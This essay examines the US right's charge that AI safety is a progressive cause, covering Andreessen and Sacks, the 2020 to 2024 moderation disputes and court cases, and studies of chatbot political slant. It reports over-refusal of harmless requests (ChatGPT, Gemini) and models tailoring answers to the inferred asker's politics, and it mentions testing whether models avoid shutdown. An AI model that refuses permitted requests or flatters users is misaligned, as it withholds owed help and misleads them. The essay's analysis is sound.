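# Why parts of the US right distrust AI safety as a progressive cause

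## What the charge says and what people mean by AI safety

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to build weapons of mass destruction. Part of the US political right regards this work as a progressive cause. These critics believe that left-leaning donors fund it, that left-leaning staff run it, and that it will end with government officials and a few large technology companies deciding what AI may tell people. Other conservatives reject the charge and want AI restrained for their own reasons.

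David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge in a 2025 post on X. Barack Obama had shared a warning about AI and job losses, and Sacks called this part of an influence operation. He wrote that billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, were behind it. He said they had a long record of funding left-wing causes and wanted global control of AI, which he called "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions."

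*In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025), by an AI safety writer who thinks Sacks is badly wrong, reprints the post and summarises an episode of the podcast Sacks co-hosts. According to the summary, the hosts said that people who warn about AI get their funding from hardcore leftists and want a government-run AI to spread left-wing values. They also said that before Trump's election the country was on its way to letting only two or three companies have the computing power for advanced AI.

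### The four claims

Sacks and his co-hosts ran together four claims:

1. AI safety's people and money are left-wing.
2. Its agenda is progressive.
3. It enables censorship.
4. It serves large AI companies.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about people and money is the easiest to check, since federal law makes larger political donations public and many foundations publish their grants. A heavy tilt toward Democrats among funders and staff would support the claim, while Republican donors or Republicans in senior posts would count against it. The podcast hosts emphasized that the AI company Anthropic had hired former Biden officials; their critic replied that it also employs policy staff aligned with Republicans. Proving this claim would not settle the other three, because the politics of people who warn about a danger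 do not determine whether the danger is real.

The evidence about AI safety's agenda is in the texts of orders and bills. The Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110) because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. A reader can test that claim by going through the order and the bills that safety groups back, and separating the parts about weapons and loss of control from the parts about discrimination. The claim is stronger if safety groups lobbied for the discrimination rules, and weaker if they asked only for tests that conservative legislators also support.

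The censorship claim has drawn the most heated language. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Sacks, said in a December 2024 interview that AI companies were "born as censorship machines", as UnHerd (2024) reported. Sacks has said that the danger he sees in AI is more like Orwell's *1984* than *The Terminator*, according to DeSoto, in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. Records of officials or safety groups pressing companies to suppress lawful opinion would help test the claim. So would measurements of whether a model's answers favour one party, and whether the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests also causes any tilt.

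Andreessen (2023) set out the claim about large companies in his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using a story that economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they sincerely thought it was ruinous, and bootleggers wanted it banned because they profited from selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, sincere believers in catastrophe lend legitimacy to chief executives who want rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The usual name for this is regulatory capture. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 crash. The biggest banks grew even bigger after it passed.

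Andreessen acknowledges that the argument would hold even if the Baptists were right about the danger, so it cannot show that AI is safe. One could test it by looking at which companies lobbied for and against a given rule, and whether small developers have to comply. Andreessen has an interest of his own, since his firm invests in technology start-ups. But the suspicion is not limited to him or to the right. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported a similar worry that a donor-funded network was pushing AI catastrophe up the agenda in ways that might benefit leading AI companies with ties to it.

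### Three kinds of work that share a word

Much of the quarrel turns on the word "safety", which people use for three activities.

AI safety, in the sense defined above, means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. A typical task is to test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators ask the model the questions an attacker would need answered, and specialists judge whether its answers help more than a search engine would.

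AI ethics deals with harm that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair decisions. For example, an auditor might give a program that ranks job applicants pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, one common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans, and compare the scores.

Content moderation means removing, demoting or labelling what users post online. For example, a moderator might take down a post that falsely says the Pope has died. Companies often call the department that does this "trust and safety". In *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey*, Sacks told Torenberg that Twitter's team was a "euphemistically named censorship department".

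Of the three tasks, only taking down the post removes something a person has said. The weapons test checks what a machine can do, and the résumé audit checks how a machine treats people. A critic can overlook this difference by reasoning that because safety teams took down lawful posts, and AI safety people want power over AI models, AI safety people must want to take down lawful speech. That conclusion follows only if "safety" means the same thing in both premises.

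In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen starts with people who fear that AI will kill everyone, then says that a newer worry about hate speech and misinformation "somewhat took over" their movement. He then turns to the fights over social media and warns readers against letting "the thought police" suppress AI. In a manifesto that October, he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" together as names for a campaign against technology, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the June essay, objected that the people who fear extinction are not the people who worry about hate speech and misinformation. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is perhaps the best known of those predicting that AI will cause human extinction and is not regarded as a progressive scold.

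Supporters of AI safety also use the term loosely. When Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. This use is far broader than the one defined here, and it lets projects that many conservatives oppose benefit from the near-universal wish to stop bioweapons. The next government separated the two meanings in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He told a parliamentary committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that it would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

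Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and ethics researchers are. They took 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by vocabulary, and looked at who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side, though about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Their definition of safety is somewhat wider than catastrophe prevention, since it includes the reliability of present-day systems. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

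The ethics side fits the conservative description better. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, places it in a left-leaning coalition that largely dislikes AI products, and describes the typical safety advocate as fond of technology. (Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety.)

Still, the critics' charge has some basis. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas can use the same methods to make it refuse a joke or an opinion. By mid-2023, OpenAI was blocking hateful, violent and adult content in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). People who work in trust and safety also see AI as part of their field, and Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) devoted a podcast to what that field can contribute to AI governance. Andreessen's more serious argument rests on this overlap between AI safety and content moderation.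 He grants that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography, but says that once a system for doing so exists, agencies and activists will keep demanding that it restrict more. He bases this prediction on social media, and it would take evidence to show whether AI safety has followed the same course.

### Effective altruism

Sacks's billionaires come from effective altruism, a movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Early priorities included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Some members then reasoned that future people matter too, and that extinction would prevent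 any of them from ever living, so preventing it should come before almost anything else. This view, known as longtermism, led them to focus on AI.

The movement's largest funder was slow to support it. Justen recounts that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of what became Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025), sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. By 2016 his organisation had made AI risk an official area for grants.

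It is unclear who counts as an effective altruist. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as someone people consider aligned with effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, points out that Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, though Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. AI safety has also grown beyond the movement. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the cause.

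Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. The figure covers the whole movement, including people who donate to malaria charities, so it is only a hint about AI safety. Some of the hostility has little to do with party. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence company Palantir, accuses effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) includes the complaint that the movement asks Americans "to care less about america". The complaint is unkind but has some basis. Someone who gives a stranger in Malawi the same weight as a neighbour in Ohio will struggle to persuade a politician who runs on putting America first, whichever party each supports.

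### Camps on the right

Sacks, Andreessen and Sankar speak for one part of the right. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative, divides the right into three parts.

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump. They want AI built fast with little regulation, partly because they expect it to bring cures and growth, and partly because they believe the United States is in a race with China that it could lose. They also want federal preemption, a national law or policy that overrides state AI laws. The tech right is the smallest camp but probably the strongest, because of its money and access to the White House. Trump mostly sides with it. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reported that he has said the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change.

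The populist right distrusts large technology companies and fears for workers, children and local communities. Its best-known voices are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah share some of its worries. Its proposals include limiting minors' use of chatbots and the building of data centres. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a Washington conference alongside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to call for restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, according to Texas Public Radio, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator, and China cut off from American AI.

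Most elected Republicans belong to neither group. They are pro-business and wary of regulation, and many have thought little about AI. They usually vote with the tech right but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay for their own power. The American Conservative writer credits only a few in this camp, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, with trying to balance the competing interests.

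These labels fit loosely. The same writer quotes Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to Alliance for a Better Future, as a spokesman for conservative scepticism about AI, but Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists that group among the tech right's allies. Not every conservative who likes the technology accepts the charge against those who fear it, either. A columnist in PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) wrote that calling the warnings a manufactured hoax was unhelpful, and that the country should accept a slowdown where prudence called for one.

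Even the claim about large companies divides the right. Andreessen expects big firms to capture any regulator, so he favors very little regulation. Bannon fears the power of the same firms and wants a regulator to restrain them.

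## From social media moderation to the first chatbots, 2020 to early 2024

Many conservatives first heard of AI safety in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and well-known scientists had begun to warn about human extinction. They had already spent three years fighting social media platforms over deleted posts, and they had been right about some of the deletions. By then, they understood "safety" as a corporate euphemism for deleting posts.

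### The laptop, the virus and the board

In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story about emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story, and Facebook showed it to fewer people while fact-checkers looked into it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Supreme Court justices recount that the FBI had warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked material before the election, and that the companies believed this was such a leak.

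They were wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, admitted in an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it (Meta, 2024). Some Republicans suspect that the FBI meant its warning to bury the story, although the bureau gave the warning while Trump was president and Zuckerberg described no request to suppress the article.

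The COVID-19 removals affected far more people. Facebook had removed some false health claims since 2018, such as rumours about the polio vaccine in Pakistan. In early 2020 it began deleting posts about bogus cures and demoting posts that said the virus had escaped from a laboratory. A year later it started deleting the laboratory posts too. By August 2021 it had taken down more than 20 million pieces of content worldwide under its COVID-19 rules, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Mark Zuckerberg letter*. Facebook later allowed the laboratory theory again. It was a reasonable hypothesis, and the FBI and the Department of Energy came to think it was probably correct, though other intelligence agencies disagreed.

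Biden's White House spent much of 2021 pressing Facebook to act against vaccine misinformation. Rob Flaherty, its director of digital strategy, objected when Facebook demoted a Tucker Carlson video about a vaccine instead of removing it. He wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." A colleague told the company that the White House was "considering our options." Officials publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

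In his letter, Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong and regretted not having been more outspoken about it, but he also wrote that taking posts down had been Facebook's choice and that "we own our decisions". Representative Matt Rosendale, in a post that Rep. Harshbarger's office reproduced, concluded that the Biden administration had "hijacked" social media companies to censor conservatives and cover up Biden family corruption. The letter is good evidence of months of pressure over COVID-19, but not that the administration suppressed the laptop story, which happened in October 2020, before Biden took office.

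In spring 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The department intended the board to coordinate its own work on disinformation, CNN (2022) reported, but suspended it in May after weeks of attacks and abolished it in August. Michael Chertoff, who had run the department under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, a Clinton-era deputy attorney general, led a review that found no need for the board, according to the Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*. They said the department still had to be able to deal with disinformation that threatened national security. We can only guess what the board would have done, because it never got going.

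Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and gave internal documents to several journalists, who published them as the Twitter Files. Many readers on the right took them as proof that the government had been directing Twitter's moderation. Twitter's own lawyers disputed this in 2023, while defending the company against a lawsuit over its ban on Trump. They argued that the files contained no specific government demand to remove content, let alone one backed by a threat, CNN (2023) reported. They described the FBI's messages as general updates about foreign interference. Twitter needed to show that it had acted on its own, but anyone could check the lawyers' description against the published files. The Washington Times (2023), a conservative paper, reported that the lawyers were contradicting Musk.

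### What the courts decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the government in 2022. Two lower courts found that officials had probably coerced platforms or "significantly encouraged" them to remove lawful speech. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in June 2024, but it did not find that the officials had acted properly.

The Court decided only that these plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring this case. They wanted an order restraining officials' future conduct, so they had to show a real risk of future harm, trace that harm to the defendants, and show that the order would prevent it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that to trace the harm, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted that plaintiff's posts on the topic.

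Most of the plaintiffs could not show this. Facebook had announced tougher COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to showing it. But the pressure had largely subsided by the time she sued, and the Court considered it speculative that officials would cause new restrictions on her posts.

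Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but the Court did not say whether its conduct broke the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented with two colleagues, called the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". He cited a Facebook executive's explanation that the company had removed the laboratory posts because "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the conservative account, though it is in some tension with the majority's point that Facebook moved first. Facebook may have already been tightening its rules and then tightened them further under pressure.

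The Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026. Three agencies, including the Surgeon General's office, agreed not to pressure platforms to suppress speech, according to The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026). Officials may still give companies information and publicly call a post wrong, as long as they do not threaten punishment, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News reported that the order lasts ten years, covers only the plaintiffs' accounts and posts by Missouri and Louisiana officials, and includes no admission of wrongdoing.

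Senator Eric Schmitt had brought the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general. A subheading in his office's statement, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), said that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. That is too strong, because by 2026 the defendant agreed with the plaintiffs. Trump had condemned the Biden-era pressure in an order on the first day of his second term. We therefore can't infer from the settlement how a court would have ruled.

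### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen made the connection to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, a year before the Supreme Court ruled. He wrote that he had watched the "trust and safety" wars from a front-row seat. His argument has five steps:

1. Any platform that carries or generates speech will restrict some of it.
2. Once a company has a system for restricting even the worst material, government agencies and activists will demand that it restrict more and more. Andreessen calls this slippery slope "an inevitability".
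3. The same worries about hate speech and misinformation are now moving from social media to AI, under the name "AI alignment".
4. Aligning an AI with human values means choosing whose values. The people choosing come from a narrow slice of the American coastal elite, and most of the world does not share their ideology.
5. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so control over what it may say will matter far more than control over social media did.

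Andreessen applies "alignment" to people who worry about harmful speech and reserves "AI safety" for those who fear extinction. This usage is odd, because researchers generally use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and people who feared extinction were using the word long before 2023. The fourth step still holds despite the confused terms, because whoever trains a chatbot has to decide how it will answer a question about abortion, and no answer will seem neutral to everyone.

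The argument depends mostly on its second step, which the history of moderation only half supports. Facebook went from deleting rumours about polio vaccines to deleting a theory that the FBI now considers likely, which looks like a slippery slope. But Facebook later dropped its ban on the theory and stopped demoting stories in the United States before fact-checkers had reviewed them. Homeland Security abolished its board within months, and Twitter's new owner published its internal files. These reversals, all within a few years, suggest that the escalation was not inevitable.

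On AI, the essay offered little more than a prediction. Fortune noted at the time that Andreessen did not cite a specific case of AI censorship going too far. Axios reported that the list of enemies in his October manifesto included "sustainability", "ESG" and "social responsibility" as well as "existential risk". By then he was treating the fear of extinction as part of the vocabulary of progressive business.

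### "Woke" AI and "communist" AI

Andreessen could have cited examples from ChatGPT. In January 2023 Nate Hochman, a writer at National Review, asked it for a story in which Trump beat Biden in 2020. It refused, on the grounds that this would be a false election narrative, but it wrote one in which Hillary Clinton beat Trump in 2016. Weeks later, users found that it would write a poem admiring Biden but not one admiring Trump.

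That February, OpenAI replied that its guidelines barred the people who rate the model's answers from favouring any political group, and that any such bias was a bug. This is plausible. A chatbot learns from ratings of sample answers and applies the pattern to requests that nobody rated, so it can treat two politicians differently without anyone deciding that it should. Still, the difference in treatment was real, and the election refusal looked very much like a social media rule carried over to a chatbot. These were also single conversations, and a chatbot may answer the same request differently the next time. Determining whether a model leans left overall requires testing it on many questions.

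Musk had been making a similar complaint since December 2022, when he wrote that training AI to be "woke", which to him meant training it to lie, was deadly. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He told Tucker Carlson in April that he would build a rival, truth-seeking AI, and he announced his company xAI in July. Musk evidently saw no conflict between fearing advanced AI and fearing progressive AI, because he regarded a powerful AI trained to lie as a danger in its own right.

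Peter Thiel, an investor and early backer of Trump, had an older and different objection. In a 2018 debate at Stanford, he said that cryptocurrency was libertarian and AI was communist. He argued that AI gives an advantage to whoever has the most data and computing power, which helps a central government watch and manage its people, and that the Chinese Communist Party likes it for that reason. This objection doesn't depend on chatbots having a political bias. JD Vance, whose career Thiel had supported, later discussed the idea in public. But in March 2024, as a senator, Vance raised a concern closer to Musk's. He wrote that a partisan group might use AI to spread left-wing bias throughout the information economy, and he gave Google's Gemini as an example.

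Critics' most vivid case had come a few weeks earlier, in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for historical pictures got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it apparently refused to draw white people. Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

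In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors in Gemini's image generation. First, he wrote, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that users around the world who asked for a football player would not always get someone of the same ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for cases where a range makes no sense. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

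Google had every reason to call the episode an accident, but its account fits the pictures, since a company trying to flatter minorities is unlikely to have shown them in Nazi uniforms. The conservative complaint does not depend on malice, however. Google made a choice about values when it decided that its pictures should be diverse, and it released the product without noticing that this choice made its pictures of Vikings historically inaccurate. A staff with more varied politics would plausibly have noticed sooner.

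### How far the comparison holds

A chatbot's refusal resembles a deleted post. In both cases, employees of a private company write rules around vague words like "hateful" and "misleading", software applies the rules millions of times, and the mistakes may mostly affect one political side. Officials and activists can also pressure the company.

The law on social media moderation is fairly clear. According to the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects platforms when they create expressive products. A platform can therefore claim to be exercising free speech when it chooses to delete posts, while a government that forces it to delete them may be violating the Constitution. The Court reserved final judgment on the Texas and Florida laws that limited moderation, and the case did not concern chatbots.

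A chatbot's refusal is in one way milder than the deletion of a social media post, because it silences nobody. Someone who wants a poem about Trump can still write it. AI is worse in another way, because a person who gets a slanted summary may never learn what the chatbot left out and so can't complain, as someone whose post disappears can.

Preventing catastrophe has much less in common with either. A rule against helping people grow anthrax applies equally to Democrats and Republicans and favours no disputed opinion. Much of the work, such as protecting a model from thieves or testing whether it tries to avoid being shut down, does not concern what the model tells the public. Andreessen himself accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would respond by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, so on this point he disagrees with safety advocates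 mainly about the remedy. Nobody has traced the poem, the election story or the Vikings to a rule about weapons or loss of control.

The two kinds of restriction can still overlap. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about making viruses more contagious, the model might also refuse to explain the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, because that theory is partly about such research. To a conservative user, this would look like a repeat of early 2021, when Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

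When White House officials wanted Facebook to remove more posts about vaccines, they hinted at penalties involving antitrust law and Section 230, which have nothing to do with vaccines. An agency that could block the release of an AI model because of weapons risks would have a similar hold over the company, and a future official might use it to influence what the model says about elections. People can worry about this without thinking that anyone in AI safety is a progressive or a censor. But the worry applies to every power the government has over these companies, including the antitrust powers that many populist conservatives want it to use. The 2026 settlement suggests a narrower protection that would let officials tell companies what they have found but forbid them to threaten punishment over lawful speech.

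## Whether AI models lean left and whether safety training is the cause

Researchers test a model for political slant, a measurable tendency to favour one party or ideology, by asking it many questions and scoring the answers by a fixed rule. Some give the model quizzes written for people, some ask Americans to judge its answers, and some give it the same task from a left-wing and a right-wing position. Most of these tests have found a lean to the left, though its size depends heavily on how the researchers ask. There is much less evidence that training models not to help with weapons and other dangerous uses causes the lean.

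### Questionnaires

The best-known quiz is the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Test-takers pick one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website scores the answers on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, began giving ChatGPT quizzes of this kind within weeks of its release in late 2022. He later tested 24 models, and their answers were consistently left of centre, according to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Not every early model fitted this pattern. *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023) reports that university researchers tested 14 models in 2023 and placed ChatGPT and GPT-4 furthest towards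 the libertarian left and Meta's LLaMA furthest towards the authoritarian right.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, objected that the Political Compass quiz produces unstable answers. They gave its 62 statements to ten models without requiring them to choose an option. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, and even the most compliant model failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Models that didn't choose usually said that an AI has no opinions, and often went on to give arguments for both sides. Earlier testers had avoided this by ordering the models to choose, but answers obtained that way may reveal little about what a model tells ordinary users who don't press it to take a side.

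Trivial changes in wording also changed the forced answers. When Röttger and his colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, a bigger gap than the one between Biden and Trump on the quiz's 2020 chart. When they asked for free-form writing instead of a multiple-choice answer, two models switched from agreeing to disagreeing on about a third of the statements, and most of the changes on economic questions were towards the right.

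Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to claims about a model's exact position than to claims about its general direction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Across 300 set-ups that varied the language, instructions and answer format, most of the eight models still leaned libertarian-left on average, though their positions varied considerably.

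A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to 500 highly partisan survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. Adding one sentence that presented the asker as a conservative Republican lowered this to 14–43%. Presenting the asker as a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far, partly because they had less room to move left.

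Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models treat an unidentified questioner as an academic and give the answer an academic would like. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. If they are right, some of the measured slant comes from models tailoring answers to please the questioner, and a chatbot that sounds progressive to a professor may sound conservative to a Republican. The slant would still matter, because a user who doesn't mention politics may well get answers similar to those the professor gets.

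### What Americans see in the answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

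Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean in AI models. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Because Democrats saw the lean too, it is much harder to explain it by saying that Republicans put the centre further to the right.

These are perceptions, and people can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. But most of the questions involved competing values, which facts alone can't settle. The researchers also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

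### How a paired prompt becomes a score

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests of political bias in their models in late 2025. Anthropic's came out while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), so both companies had a reason to want favorable results.

Anthropic gives a model two requests for the same task, one from each political side. For example, one prompt might ask for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that it weakens it. A second AI model, the grader, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* scores each pair using the probability that the grader assigns to "similarly helpful".

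Suppose the grader assigns a 25% probability to "the first is better", 5% to "the second is better" and 70% to "similarly helpful". The pair passes because 70% is above the 50% threshold. If the model had written three detailed paragraphs for the law and a few bullet points against it, the grader might have assigned only 15% to "similarly helpful", and the pair would have failed. The final score is the share of pairs that pass, so a model that passed 1,269 of the 1,350 pairs would score 94%.

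*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how even-handedly models respond to pairs of prompts on the same topic, one written from a left-leaning view and the other from a right-leaning one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude was also the grader, which looks like a conflict of interest, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of a sample of pairs. The set-up may also have helped Claude because Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which tell them to be balanced on politics, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

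The score also does not measure which side a model favors. A pair fails whether the model did better work for the left or the right, so Llama's 66% does not show that it leans left.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions pulled the answers away from neutrality more than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT about politics.

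### Independent tests in 2026

In May 2026, Phan and his colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks, used a stricter test. They looked for double standards in tone and framing as well as in effort. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it produced a long list of harms under headings such as "Patriarchy". When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to attack any religion as a whole and instead offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Either answer might be defensible on its own, and a user would have to see both to notice the difference.

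GPT-5.5 scored 38% on their measure of consistent tone, and no commercial model scored above 47.4%. But GPT-5.5 scored 90% when they ran Anthropic's test on it. A chatbot can apparently put similar effort into both sides while hedging far more for one.

The most widely discussed result came from the Washington Post in June. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) used questions from the Westwood study and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as being built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

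The Post's test limited ChatGPT's answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique by a writer who thinks the Post exaggerated the bias, reran the test and removed its constraints one by one. Finally, it dropped questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

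| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

The Post's headline figure is thus a poor guide to what ordinary users see, but a mostly mild left lean remains, especially in ChatGPT. The critic also had AI graders judge the overall leaning of the answers under the fairest conditions. They placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only about one in ten was solidly left. They judged 81% of Claude's answers even-handed and 16% centre-left.

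In October 2026 a research studio called Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and required them to name one candidate. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. OpenAI objected that its consumer app declines to answer this question, and Convovo had confirmed that it does decline. Röttger's objection to forced choices also applies here.

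The researchers then turned off web search for 30 races. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. Grok's Republican choices therefore seem to have come largely from the websites it consulted, while GPT favored Democrats even without web search.

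### Where the lean comes from

A model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Musk blamed this stage in July 2025, complaining that the internet held far more left-wing rubbish than right-wing rubbish. "The right doesn't write very much!" he added in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The text also comes from many countries, and in some of them even conservatives accept government-run healthcare, which counts as left-wing in American politics.

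But text can't be the whole explanation. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that models tended to be further right after only this first stage, and moved left when companies trained them further. Other researchers found that 18 models preferred Biden to Trump, and that this preference was stronger after the later training.

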